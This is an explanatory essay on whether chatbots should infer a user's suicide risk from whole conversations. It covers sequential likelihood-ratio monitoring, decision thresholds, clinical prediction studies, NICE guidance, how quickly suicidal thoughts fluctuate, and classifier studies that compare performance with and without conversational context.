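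This works because ordinary messages pull the score down. In the first example, 40% of users in danger and 2% of others sent the signal. The remaining 60% and 98% did not, so the signal's absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.61 (0.60 ÷ 0.98). A safe user therefore has a 2% chance of multiplying the score by 20 and a 98% chance of multiplying it by 0.61. The average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × (0.60 ÷ 0.98) = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1

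For a safe user, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the money ever grows by a given factor. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that the chance of *ever* doubling it is at most 50%. Similarly, the chance of ever multiplying it by 1,000 is at most 0.1%. A chatbot that flags conversations only at a score of 1,000 will therefore flag at most 0.1% of harmless conversations, however long they last. From a base rate of 0.15%, a score of 1,000 corresponds to a 60% chance of danger.

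The high threshold reduces sensitivity somewhat. A user who sends two independent signals with ratios of 20 and 5 reaches a score of 100, which is still below the threshold, so the chatbot does nothing. The limit on the chance of a false alarm applies to each score separately. If the score restarts with each new conversation, a safe user who has 20 conversations a week could have up to about a 2% chance of a false alarm that week. Carrying the score over between conversations solves that problem but requires the system to keep a record of the user's past signals.

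Nobody knows the true likelihood ratios, so developers must estimate them from labeled examples. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, do this to detect early when an AI agent is going to fail at a task. They estimate a running likelihood ratio from one set of examples. Then they take a separate set of successful attempts, record the highest ratio each one reaches, and set the alarm threshold so that only a small share of those peaks exceed it. This limits the false alarm rate even if the estimated ratios are poor, although the method will then catch fewer failures.

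By their formula, the second set needs at least 2,995 harmless conversations, similar to the ones the deployed system will see, to give a developer 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%. Someone must also check that these conversations are harmless.

A simpler method may do about as well. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) applied one threshold to the scores of an existing safety model, which rescored the conversation at each turn, instead of using the running ratio. They set the threshold by counting a safe conversation as a false alarm if its score crossed the threshold at *any* turn. The method was competitive with that of Sadhuka and colleagues and usually raised its alarms earlier. But on conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies, it caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. Schirmer and colleagues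 conclude that the quality of the signal limits how well a monitor can perform. Neither group tested its method on users at risk of suicide.

The running score also assumes that a user is either in danger or safe for the whole conversation. If someone chats about recipes for an hour and then falls into despair, the calm hour counts against the later signals. In the example, ten ordinary messages would cut the score to 0.007, and it would have to grow 135-fold to get back to where it started. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats monitoring as change-point detection, which looks for the moment when a stream of data starts to behave differently. One standard method resets the score to its starting value whenever the score falls below that value. The system can then react quickly to a change, but it no longer has a fixed limit on false alarms, and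 a long enough harmless conversation will trigger one.

### How sure is sure enough?

A probability becomes useful once it is clear what the chatbot will do with it. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user is in danger and *C* the cost of acting when the user is safe, both compared with doing nothing. If the chance of danger is *p*, acting brings an average gain of *pB* and an average loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when *p* is above this threshold:

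*p*\* = *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*)

Nixon and colleagues present an equivalent formula, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced to medicine almost 50 years ago. The values for harms and benefits below are made up, and only their ratios matter.

| Action | *C* | *B* | Threshold *p*\* | Does the evidence suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold dangerous details | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | Yes, with no signal at all (0.15%) |
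| Show a helpline banner | 1 | 100 | 1% | Yes, after the first signal (2.9%) |
| Call the police | 2,000 | 10,000 | 17% | No, even after two independent signals (13%) |

Withholding dangerous details has the lowest threshold because it could save a life and barely inconveniences a safe user. With these numbers, the base rate alone is high enough to justify withholding them from everyone who asks. A banner is even less of an inconvenience, but it probably does less good. The detector with 99% specificity has a PPV of 12%, which is high enough to justify showing a banner but far too low to justify calling the police.

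The detector with 99.9% specificity has a PPV of 57%, which by this table is high enough to justify calling the police. Doing so would also send them to 800,000 safe people a week. Anyone who finds that absurd must think that *C* is higher than 2,000. At that volume it surely would be, because police who got hundreds of thousands of false reports would soon stop rushing to the true ones.

For people who can't put numbers on *B* and *C*, Nixon and colleagues calculate how many times larger *B* must be than *C* for action to make sense at a given probability *p*. The answer is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, which is about 7 at 12% and about 33 at 2.9%. A developer may not be able to quantify how much harm a frightening police visit does but still have a view on whether one life-saving visit is worth seven needless ones.

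Thresholds for gentle actions can be very low. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, cite an economic study of US primary care that estimated the positive predictive value (PPV) a prediction model needs to be cost-effective. For safety planning with follow-up phone calls, a PPV of 0.8% for suicide attempts was enough. For cognitive behavioral therapy, which takes more resources, the required PPV was 1.7%. A detector can therefore be worth using even if 99% of the people it flags are false positives, as long as being flagged does not harm them.

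A PPV is also an average over everyone flagged. In a flagged group with a PPV of 12%, some users may have an 80% chance of being in danger and others 1%, and a threshold should apply to each person's own probability. That requires calibration, meaning that about 10% of the users given a 10% risk are in danger. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) show in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that a model can be poorly calibrated and still rank people perfectly. If it divides every risk by ten, the order stays the same, but a patient with a 40% risk is told 4% and turns down a biopsy he needs.

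### When a topic filter beats inference

A topic filter is also a test, with a sensitivity and a specificity of its own. Vickers and colleagues compare tests by their net benefit, which counts the true cases found and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how bad they are. For two detectors that trigger the *same action*, this leads to a simple rule. If the filter finds more true cases than inference does but also raises more false alarms, it wins when:

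*B* ÷ *C* > extra false alarms ÷ extra true cases

Suppose that over a week the filter flags 98% of users with explicit signs and 3% of everyone else, and that the people flagged in error are mainly students, novelists and worried relatives. The inference system described earlier flags 90% of the first group and 1% of the second. The filter therefore finds 96,000 more true cases but raises about 16 million more false alarms, or about 166 for each extra case. It is the better choice if helping one person in danger is worth more than 166 needless actions.

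With the made-up values in the table above, the filter is the better trigger for withholding dangerous details, where *B* is 1,000 times *C*, and inference is the better trigger for the banner, where *B* is 100 times *C*. The filter's PPV is about 5%, so it should never trigger a call to the police.

The example favors the filter because it counts only users with explicit signs as true cases, and a filter is unlikely to miss those. If the true cases included people in danger who never mention suicide, the filter's sensitivity would fall. Inference might then find more true cases than the filter and raise fewer false alarms. If it did both, it would be the better method for any positive *B* and *C*.

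The filter can also have both higher sensitivity and a lower false-alarm rate than an inference system. This is true if the system has 90% sensitivity and falsely flags 20% of safe users, like the worst properly calibrated detector in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. A developer with a detector that bad should use the filter, or not act on users' estimated risk at all.

In theory, an ideal system that infers risk from the whole conversation should never do worse, on average, than a filter that sees only the topic. David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that a decision-maker who uses Bayes' rule does at least as well, on average, with a full signal as with a garbled version of it, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The topic is a garbled version of the conversation, since anyone who has the whole text can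 work out the topic. An ideal inference system could copy the filter by flagging every mention of suicide, and it would do something else only when that was better.

The theorem assumes that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities, and no developer does. Ramdas and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark, from around 1941, that when all the evidence is very hard to weigh, an estimate based on part of it may be better. This is a respectable argument for a topic filter. The theorem also assumes that the signal stays the same no matter who uses it. If users learn that the chatbot is tracking their state of mind over months, some will stop telling it the truth, and the fuller signal will get worse. A filter has a similar problem, because users can learn to avoid the words that trigger it.

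All of this assumes that the action helps people in danger, so that *B* is positive. That is a safe assumption for showing a banner or withholding dangerous details, but refusing to discuss suicide at all might leave people in danger worse off on average. If so, *B* is negative, and no level of accuracy could justify the refusal.

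## What clinical research says about predicting suicide

Almost all the likelihood ratios in the examples so far were made up. Clinical researchers have spent decades measuring real ones, and their results are discouraging. But most of them concern a harder task than the one a chatbot faces when a user types that they want to die.

### Three different tasks

A detector can be designed to recognize suicidal ideation that a person is expressing now, to estimate whether the person is likely to act within hours or days, or to predict whether they will attempt suicide or die by suicide months or years later.

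Fanshawe and Fazel consider suicidal ideation easier to predict than death by suicide. They point out that although the two are associated, most patients with suicidal ideation do not die by suicide. A system could therefore recognize every expression of ideation and still fail to predict which people will act on it.

*Suicide Prevention in Youth*, a review of prevention research, notes that most studies of risk factors in young people have looked at the months and years before an attempt. Those studies help to show who is at greatest risk, but not when that risk is highest, which is what parents and school staff most need to know.

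### How accurate the prediction models are

The largest recent body of evidence concerns long-term prediction. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of models that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases, mostly from health records, insurance claims and national registries.

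The most trustworthy figures come from cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients and count how many later self-harm or die by suicide. In these studies, the models had a pooled sensitivity of 45% for suicide and 46% for self-harm, with a specificity of 95% for both. They therefore gave a low-risk rating to more than half of the patients who later self-harmed or died by suicide. The PPV was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm.

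Models appear much more accurate in case-control studies, which compare people known to have self-harmed with others chosen for comparison. Pooled sensitivity for self-harm in these studies was 82%, but Spittal and colleagues warn that the design overestimates accuracy. The design also lets researchers set the base rate. In one Turkish study, 45% of the 218 people had attempted suicide, and the model's PPV was 84%. At the same likelihood ratio of about 6, the PPV would be 11% in a population where 2% of people have the outcome.

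Spittal and colleagues calculated how a model would do in six populations. The pooled likelihood ratios ran from 6.5 to 9.9, so the existing models fall between the first two PPV columns:

| Outcome and population | Base rate per year | PPV at a ratio of 6 | PPV at a ratio of 10 | PPV at a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Suicide after psychiatric discharge | 0.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
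| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 8.4% | 13% | 23% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 11% | 17% | 29% |
| Self-harm after psychiatric discharge | 6.5% | 29% | 41% | 58% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 53% | 66% | 79% |

The same model can be nearly useless in the first population and right more often than not in the last. The users of a general-purpose chatbot are closest to the first population. At a suicide rate of 0.01% a year, about 1,500 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a given week. Even if all 1,500 had shown explicit signs that week, they would be only about one in 800 of the users who showed such signs.

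The table uses risks over a whole year, which makes the models look better than they would at predicting short-term danger. Warnings are most useful when they cover the next few days or weeks, but the base rate is lower over so short a period. After psychiatric discharge, 6.5% of patients self-harm within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. At a likelihood ratio of 20, the PPV is therefore 58% over a year and 30% over four weeks. A system that judges short-term danger needs stronger signals to reach the same PPV, and it can only succeed if people's behavior changes noticeably as the danger approaches.

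Most of the studies were also weak. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 to be at low risk of bias.

Still, the models find groups at much higher risk than average. In one large US study of visits to mental health specialists, the 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides in the following 90 days, about ten times their share of visits. Yet the PPV was 0.3%, so roughly 997 of every 1,000 high-scoring visits were not followed by a suicide in that period.

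### Fifty years of similar results

In a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny, 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives, and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) says that every later prospective study has had similar results.

*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) summarizes influential earlier reviews. Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues reviewed 50 years of research on risk factors and concluded that even the best-established factors "only provide a marginal improvement in diagnostic accuracy above chance". Belsher and colleagues reviewed 17 models that researchers had built and validated. They found that the models classified people well overall, but wrote that their "accuracy of predicting a future suicide event is near zero". A model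 can do well on the first measure and badly on the second because overall accuracy means little for an outcome as rare as suicide.

Corke and colleagues pooled 102 models covering 20 million people and about 107,000 suicides. Sensitivity was 44% and specificity was 84%. In the cohort studies, the PPV was 2.8%, so about 34 of every 35 people flagged did not die by suicide. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers fitted the models to deaths that had already happened.

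Corke and colleagues also tested whether more information improves prediction, which matters for any system that reads months of chats. Among models that didn't use machine learning, those with two or three risk factors did as well as those with more. The pooled odds ratio, which here compares the odds of suicide in the high-risk group with the odds in everyone else, was higher for machine learning models (11.6) than for clinical judgment (4.7), but the difference could be due to chance. Corke and colleagues suggest that machine learning could eventually do better by recognizing context, since a factor may raise risk in some circumstances and lower it in others.

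Some newer models update their estimates as a patient's circumstances change, but Spittal and colleagues conclude that these, too, appear to predict no better than traditional scales. This is only weak evidence against using trajectories, because a model can't learn much from a trajectory with one point every few months. Fanshawe and Fazel note that large routine databases don't track symptoms closely enough to capture short-term changes.

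### The guidance against risk scores

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) bases its guideline *Self-harm* (2024) on this evidence. It tells staff not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. Staff should not sort patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes either. NICE published the guideline in 2022 and last reviewed it in August 2024, without changing the recommended practice.

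NICE recommends that a mental health professional talk with the patient about why they self-harmed, what they need and how to keep them safe, instead of giving them a score. This includes a "risk formulation", which explains what makes a particular person more or less safe. NICE objects to forecasting and rationing care by category, but it still expects staff to notice when someone is getting worse. It tells primary care staff to make referral to mental health professionals a priority when a person's distress is "rising, high or sustained", or when their self-harm or suicidal intent is increasing.

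In 2025 NHS England extended the ban to all mental health practitioners in England. To explain why, its *Staying safe from suicide* reports that of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. NHS England calls this the "low-risk paradox" and takes it as proof that risk categories don't work.

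The figure doesn't prove that, because it leaves out how many of the patients who survived had the same rating. If staff rate 95% of all patients as low or no risk, the other 5% account for 20% of the deaths, and their odds of dying are almost five times as high as everyone else's. That is close to the odds ratio that Corke and colleagues found for clinical judgment, so the ratings may be informative. The figure does show that a low rating is a bad reason to stop paying attention to someone, since most of the deaths are in that group.

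Many sceptics therefore want good care for everyone, which Nielssen and colleagues call a "universal precaution". Spittal and colleagues recommend that all patients treated in hospital for self-harm get a needs assessment, treatment for any risk factors that can be changed, and follow-up care shown to work. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be to withhold dangerous details from everyone and reply carefully to everyone who raises the subject.

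American guidance is more favorable to screening. According to Spittal and colleagues, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommends screening all patients over 12 in behavioral health services for suicidal ideation. This doesn't directly contradict NICE, because asking whether someone is thinking about suicide now differs from predicting whether they will die by it.

### Why a low PPV can be good enough

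Seyedsalehi and Fazel reply that critics judge the models by the wrong standard. A model's positive predictive value depends on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on what happens to the people above it. They would rather give each patient a probability than a category, because patients just above and just below a cutoff have almost the same risk.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel give the example of OxSATS, a calculator that estimates the risk of suicide in the 12 months after self-harm. Its developers used Swedish data on more than 37,000 people, and it needs only 11 items of information. If one patient later dies by suicide and another doesn't, it gives the first a higher risk about 77% of the time. Seyedsalehi and Fazel point out that the most promising models for outcomes in hospital patients with COVID-19 score similarly, between 76% and 79%.

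In the economic study of US primary care by Ross and colleagues, the minimum PPV for cost-effectiveness was only 0.8% to 1.7% for suicide attempts. For suicide deaths, it was 0.07% for safety planning with phone calls and 0.2% for cognitive behavioral therapy. By the calculations in the table above, a model with a likelihood ratio of 7 would reach 0.07% even in the general population. This comparison is rough because the study's costs and benefits apply to primary care patients.

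Spittal and colleagues discuss the same study and express its thresholds as sensitivities. At 95% specificity, a test needs a sensitivity of at least 17% for the calls to be cost-effective and at least 36% for the therapy. The models they pooled meet both thresholds. They still object that a test with a sensitivity below 50% misses more cases than it finds, and that many of the people it misses could have benefited from the treatment.

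The strength of this objection depends on what care low-scoring patients receive. If a score decides who gets any help, more than half of those who later die or self-harm will get none, and NICE is right to forbid that use. If everyone gets decent care and a high score only adds a phone call, a low score harms no one, except perhaps through false reassurance. Fanshawe and Fazel accept this limit, saying that prediction rules should not be used in isolation to allocate treatment.

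*Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2026) criticizes the evidence behind the NICE guideline. NICE asked whether risk tools improve patients' outcomes. Answering that requires studies that compare care with and without a tool. NICE's review included only two studies, and both instead compared how well different types of staff predicted repeated self-harm. The committee said it had relied mainly on its own expertise, and it saw no need to recommend more research.

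This is a fair criticism of how NICE reached its conclusion, but it doesn't show that the tools help. Seyedsalehi and Fazel agree that nobody should introduce the tools without testing their effects on patients, and such tests are rare. One randomized trial under way in three US health systems will test whether using a prediction model reduces suicide attempts. Fazel has an interest in the outcome because he helped develop the Oxford risk models that the article cites.

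The committee feared that clinics would use low scores to deny people care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel call this a valid concern but say nobody has measured whether it happens more often with a tool than without one. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a low risk estimate that switches off safeguards, so a user whose messages sound calm gets a dangerous answer.

### How fast suicidal thoughts change

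An estimate of someone's suicide risk would stay useful for weeks if suicidal thoughts changed slowly. *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, by Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, examined how long these thoughts last in 105 adults who had had them in the past week. For 42 days, an app asked participants five times a day to rate their desire to kill themselves and their intent to do so, each from 0 to 10. On some days it also sent bursts of six surveys, ten minutes apart. The participants completed 20,255 surveys.

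Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Among people who rarely felt suicidal intent, the median episode lasted about 50 minutes. For participants whose ratings varied more, about a third of the ratings taken less than 45 minutes apart differed. Some of these differences are probably noise, since even a one-point change counted.

A person's current intent also helped predict their later intent for only two to three hours, whereas current desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours. If a chatbot conversation at noon shows that a user intends to act, it therefore gives little indication of whether they still intend to by evening.

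The results depended heavily on how often Coppersmith and colleagues surveyed participants. They estimated that a severe state of suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours using surveys spaced hours apart, but 1.4 hours using surveys ten minutes apart. Of the 31 participants who ever reported high intent, six did so only in the surveys ten minutes apart, so less frequent surveys alone would have missed their high intent.

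*Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* also found rapid change in suicidal thoughts among 54 people who had recently attempted suicide and who answered questions four times a day for 28 days. About a third of their ratings differed from the previous one by at least a standard deviation, with no clear upward or downward trend. A detector that flags only a steady rise would miss many of these changes. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* reports that thoughts of non-suicidal self-injury are usually short-lived too.

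But some people consistently think about suicide much more than others, even as their thoughts rise and fall from hour to hour. *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time?* cites research by Hallensleben and colleagues in which changes within the same person accounted for 25% of the variation in passive ideation and 36% of the variation in active ideation, so most of the variation was between people.

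It is less clear that tracking these changes helps predict what someone will do. In *A pilot study using frequent inpatient assessments of suicidal thinking*, Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues tested whether changes in psychiatric inpatients' ratings predicted suicide attempts after discharge better than their ratings at admission or their average ratings. *Multidimensional variability in ecological assessments predicts two clusters of suicidal patients* describes the result as highly accurate prediction. But the pilot had only 83 patients. Fanshawe and Fazel suggest, as a rule of thumb, at least ten outcomes for each risk factor examined. Even if a quarter of the 83 had attempted suicide, there would be enough attempts to examine only two factors.

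A study of young adults from sexual and gender minorities also supports tracking. Participants reported their mood and stressful events twice a day for 25 days. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* reports that these daily experiences predicted suicidal ideation better than baseline risk factors alone. The model ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% of the time. But it predicted ideation, so the result doesn't show that daily tracking can identify who will attempt suicide.

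### People who tell no one

All these studies depend on people reporting their suicidal thoughts, and many people don't. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that 48% of adults with suicidal ideation had not told anyone about it. Compared with those who had, they tended to have fewer social contacts but were also less likely to have frequent suicidal thoughts or severe distress, so they may be at lower risk on average.

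The more important figure is how many of the people who die by suicide had kept their thoughts secret. The same article cites a retrospective study of adults who had died by suicide, which found that 27% had never told a confidant about their suicidal thoughts and 8% had denied having them when a physician asked. The first figure is probably unreliable, because researchers have to reconstruct what a dead person said from other people's memories.

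Medical records contain even less. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, a Swedish study of people who died by suicide, looked at the records of their specialist care for physical illnesses. Only 24% had any mention of suicidal thoughts or behavior in their records from the last two years of life. About a third had seen a doctor in this kind of care in their last month, but most of them had no suicide risk assessment. The other 76% therefore includes many people whom nobody asked, so a record that doesn't mention suicidal thoughts doesn't mean the patient denied having them.

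Patients sometimes conceal a suicide attempt they have already disclosed. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* examined more than 23,000 visits to a US pediatric hospital in which staff routinely asked patients about suicide. It found 74 cases in which a patient denied ever having attempted suicide after disclosing an attempt at an earlier point. These patients also tended to deny recent suicidal thoughts. A system with a record of the earlier disclosure could detect the contradiction, but a classifier that scored only the denial would miss it.

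NHS England attributes denials of suicidal thoughts to shame and fear, including fear of being sent to a hospital, and tells staff not to take a denial at face value. Who is asking also affects disclosure. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022) note in *Non-disclosing youth* that young people who disclose suicidal thoughts would rather tell friends and family than a mental health professional.

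People may tell a chatbot things that they don't tell a clinician. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she had kept from her therapist. But one case can't show how often this happens, and people who fear being hospitalized could start to fear chatbots too if they learn that a chatbot alerts others.

### From clinic records to chat text

The rarity of suicide limits prediction from chats as much as from clinic records. More text doesn't change the base rate, so a chatbot that tried to predict which users will die by suicide would need likelihood ratios far above those of any pooled group of clinical models.

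The accuracy measured for clinical models doesn't carry over to chatbots. Clinical models rely heavily on diagnoses, hospital admissions and prescriptions, which a chatbot seldom has. It has the user's own words instead, sometimes from minutes before a crisis. These differences could make a chatbot better or worse than the clinical models at judging short-term danger. Even within medicine, accuracy varies widely between populations. Spittal and colleagues list a model for patients of an American Indian health service with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, which is barely better than guessing.

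A few of the clinical models analyzed text, but it came from health records. In one British case-control study, software that analyzed such records had a likelihood ratio of 6.3 for self-harm within 30 days. A clinician's notes are a poor substitute for chat because a trained person has already asked questions, interpreted the answers and written down what seemed important.

Chat companies also lack the outcome data that make clinical studies possible. Researchers can link health records to hospital admissions and death registers, while a company usually has only a transcript. If human raters label the transcripts, a classifier can learn to match their judgments of who sounds suicidal. A close match is evidence that the classifier recognizes ideation, but little evidence that it can predict an attempt.

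Researchers can at least check text against what people report feeling at the time. In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) captured the screens of 79 adults every five seconds while they used their phones, and repeatedly asked them about their suicidal thoughts over 28 days. These self-reports are a better standard than a rater's guess, though they still depend on honest answers.

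The studies of rapid change matter for any chatbot that remembers past conversations, because different facts go out of date at different speeds. A past suicide attempt stays relevant for years, and it was the most common predictor in the models that Corke and colleagues pooled, appearing in 68 of the 102. A statement of intent from last night is a good reason to ask again today, but it is weak evidence about how the person feels now. A safety summary that stored both as "high risk" would lose this difference.

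Chats also give a patchier record than the surveys did. Coppersmith and colleagues prompted people at chosen times and paid them 25 cents for each completed survey, but chatbot users write when they feel like it. A two-day gap may mean that someone is better, busy or too distressed to type, and the system has no rating for that period.

A chatbot has one advantage over a database because it can ask people about their risk. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk* summarizes a 2018 study of patients who had self-harmed. Most risk scales did no better than the patients' own ratings of their risk, and some did considerably worse. NHS England advises asking openly about suicidal thoughts and says that doing so does not plant the idea. It adds that such questions are never enough on their own to assess risk. Its advice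 is for trained practitioners who can follow up on the answer, so a chatbot that asks needs somewhere to refer people who say yes.

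## Classifier studies with and without conversational context

Most text classifiers are designed only to recognize suicidal ideation, which is easier than predicting an attempt. Researchers give a model some text and compare the risk level it assigns with a human rater's label. If conversation-level risk inference is better than a message-level classifier, the same model should score higher when it is also given the surrounding messages. Few studies test this directly, and most instead compare a new model that processes whole conversations with an older one that also differs in other ways.

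### How a detector reads a conversation

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole conversation and ask it for a rating. The conversation must fit in the model's window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Many older classifiers have a window of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they cut off long chats. Today's chatbots can take in very long chats, but their accuracy can fall as a conversation grows.

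A model can also process a conversation in two stages. SR-BERT, built for the Israeli online crisis service Sahar, first converts each message into several hundred numbers that represent its meaning, along with a marker for who wrote it. A second network then processes the results in order. The model can therefore cover a whole chat and learn that "yes" means something different after a question about suicide than after one about the weather.

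A third method keeps a running score instead of the text. Each new message adds to the score, and older messages gradually count for less:

new score = *d* × old score + score of the latest message

Suppose *d* is 0.9 and the alarm goes off at 0.8 (both numbers are made up). One message that scores 0.85 triggers the alarm at once. If every message scores 0.1, the sixteenth triggers it. If every message scores 0.05, the alarm never goes off, because the total levels off at 0.5. Choosing *d* is difficult because no single rate of decay suits both suicidal intent, which can pass within hours, and a past attempt, which stays relevant for years.

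*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes a running score for a different problem, users who misuse a chatbot over several turns. The basic version is a weighted sum of three measures: how far the conversation has drifted from its opening subject, how much sensitive information has built up, and whether the chatbot has begun to refuse less. Decay can be added for very long sessions.

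The weighted sum had an AUC of about 0.60, little better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random bad conversation above a random harmless one. A small neural network that learned to combine signals from turn to turn reached 0.919 on a test set of conversations written by people. On the same test set, one general safety model given the full transcript reached 0.997, but another reached only 0.695, so the benefit of using the full transcript depends on the model.

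### The same conversation, with and without context

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *SuiChat-CN*. They collected 258,228 messages from 20 public Chinese-language Telegram groups about suicide and searched them for 3,508 warning words and phrases. For each match, they gathered the messages before and after it, up to 30 messages or one hour. This produced 13,312 segments, averaging 19 messages and between four and five participants. Each segment belongs to one of six categories: irrelevant, depressed mood, suicidal ideation, talk of methods or plans, suicide attempt, and abuse or encouragement aimed at someone else.

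More than 40 language models then sorted the segments into these categories. In the main comparison, the prompt included three solved examples per category. The models received either the whole segment, the segment with the warning words masked, or only the flagged message. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the six categories.

| Model | Whole segment | Warning words masked | Flagged message alone | Loss without context |
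|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | 77.3 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 72.8 | 74.7 | 72.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 69.2 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.1 | 75.1 | 72.3 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.7 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 60.4 | 67.9 | −5.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.6 | 54.8 | 51.4 | 7.2 |

Wang and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their statement that context is "essential for reliable risk assessment". Of the 44 models with full results, 37 did worse without context and seven did better, and the median loss was 3.4 points. The choice of model can matter more than the context, since GPT-5 scored higher with a single message than GPT-4o mini did with the whole conversation.

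Weaker models depended more on context. The median loss was 7.2 points among the nine models that scored below 60 on whole segments and 2.8 points among the 17 that scored at least 70. Perhaps strong models get more out of a single message because they can already interpret the slang.

The exceptions are probably due more to the prompts than to context. Qwen3-32B scored 70.2 on whole segments without solved examples in the prompt and 62.5 with them. The extra text seems to have hurt its performance, and removing the context may have helped by shortening the prompt. Kimi K2 also scored higher without the examples, at 76.3. Differences of a few points between conditions can therefore depend on how researchers write the prompt.

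Results were more consistent after training. Wang and colleagues trained seven open models on labeled segments, and all seven then scored 2.8 to 9.3 points lower with the flagged message alone than with context. The largest drop was for Qwen3-32B, which had scored better without context before training. Models may need training in how to use a conversation before it helps them much.

The design has two biases, which probably work in opposite directions. The first exaggerates the value of context. The annotators saw the whole segment, so their labels reflect the context, and a model given one message is graded against information it didn't receive. The second bias comes from selecting segments with a word list. The flagged message always contains a warning sign, so a model without context still gets what may be the most revealing line in the conversation. In real use, a message-level classifier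 would have to find that line among thousands of others. The word list also excludes people who never use a listed word, for whom context might matter most.

Other features of the study make the result hard to apply to chatbots. A segment includes messages sent after the flagged one, which a live system would not yet have, and other people's reactions, such as a friend explaining that someone is only upset about losing a game. Wang and colleagues also used votes by 17 language models to label part of their material, and they left the 36% of conversations on which too few models agreed out of training and evaluation. Context may make the biggest difference in those hard cases.

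### Slang, masked words and late evidence

Of the high-risk segments, 37.6% contained only implicit signals, such as abbreviations, euphemisms and sound-alike words. A topic filter that covered only explicit terms would miss them. But this figure comes from a shortened list with 52 explicit terms, compared with 2,142 on the full list, so some of these segments may contain explicit terms that the short list left out. A filter can also cover slang, as the researchers' word list did. The figure therefore supports improving word lists as much as it supports reading the conversation, though word lists become less effective as slang changes.

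The test with masked words is more informative about context. Hiding every warning word lowered GPT-5's score by only 1.9 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.6, while Kimi K2's rose by 1.9. Across the 44 models, the median loss was about 2 points. The rest of the conversation evidently contains much of the same information as the warning words, which would explain why removing either one has a limited effect. The test may overstate what the models can do, though, because a visible mask reveals that a warning word was there.

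Averages also obscure the models' lower accuracy on slang in the most serious cases. Overall, the models correctly classified 68.3% of segments dominated by plain terms and 66.9% of those dominated by slang, a difference that could be due to chance. For suicide attempts alone, the figures were 57.6% and 44.5%.

Wang and colleagues also tested how early the signs appear by showing eight models only the first part of each segment. Average accuracy was 31 points higher when the models read the whole segment than when they read the first 30%. The models recognized irrelevant conversations almost from the start, but with 30% of the text they identified only 27% to 52% of suicide attempts. The researchers see this as a reason for continuous monitoring. Part of the rise occurs because the flagged message can come anywhere in the segment, and a model that has read only the first 30% often hasn't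 reached it. The result shows that a chatbot shouldn't settle on a low risk estimate after the opening messages, but it doesn't measure how much context helps a model judge a message it has already seen.

### Two crisis lines

Crisis-line chats resemble chatbot conversations more than group chats do, because one person asks for help and another replies. Counselors at the crisis line Sahar labeled about 17,000 chats, which averaged just over 50 messages each. They marked 17.7% as showing suicidal thoughts and another 1% as showing imminent risk, meaning suicidal behavior was likely within hours or days.

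An earlier model for the same service used only the help-seeker's messages and cut off long chats. SR-BERT, which uses both sides of the full conversation, raised sensitivity by 19%. The share of chats classified as not involving suicide risk that actually did involve it fell from 8.3% to 5.2%. The added context accounts for only part of the improvement, because SR-BERT was also trained on a list of psychological risk factors.

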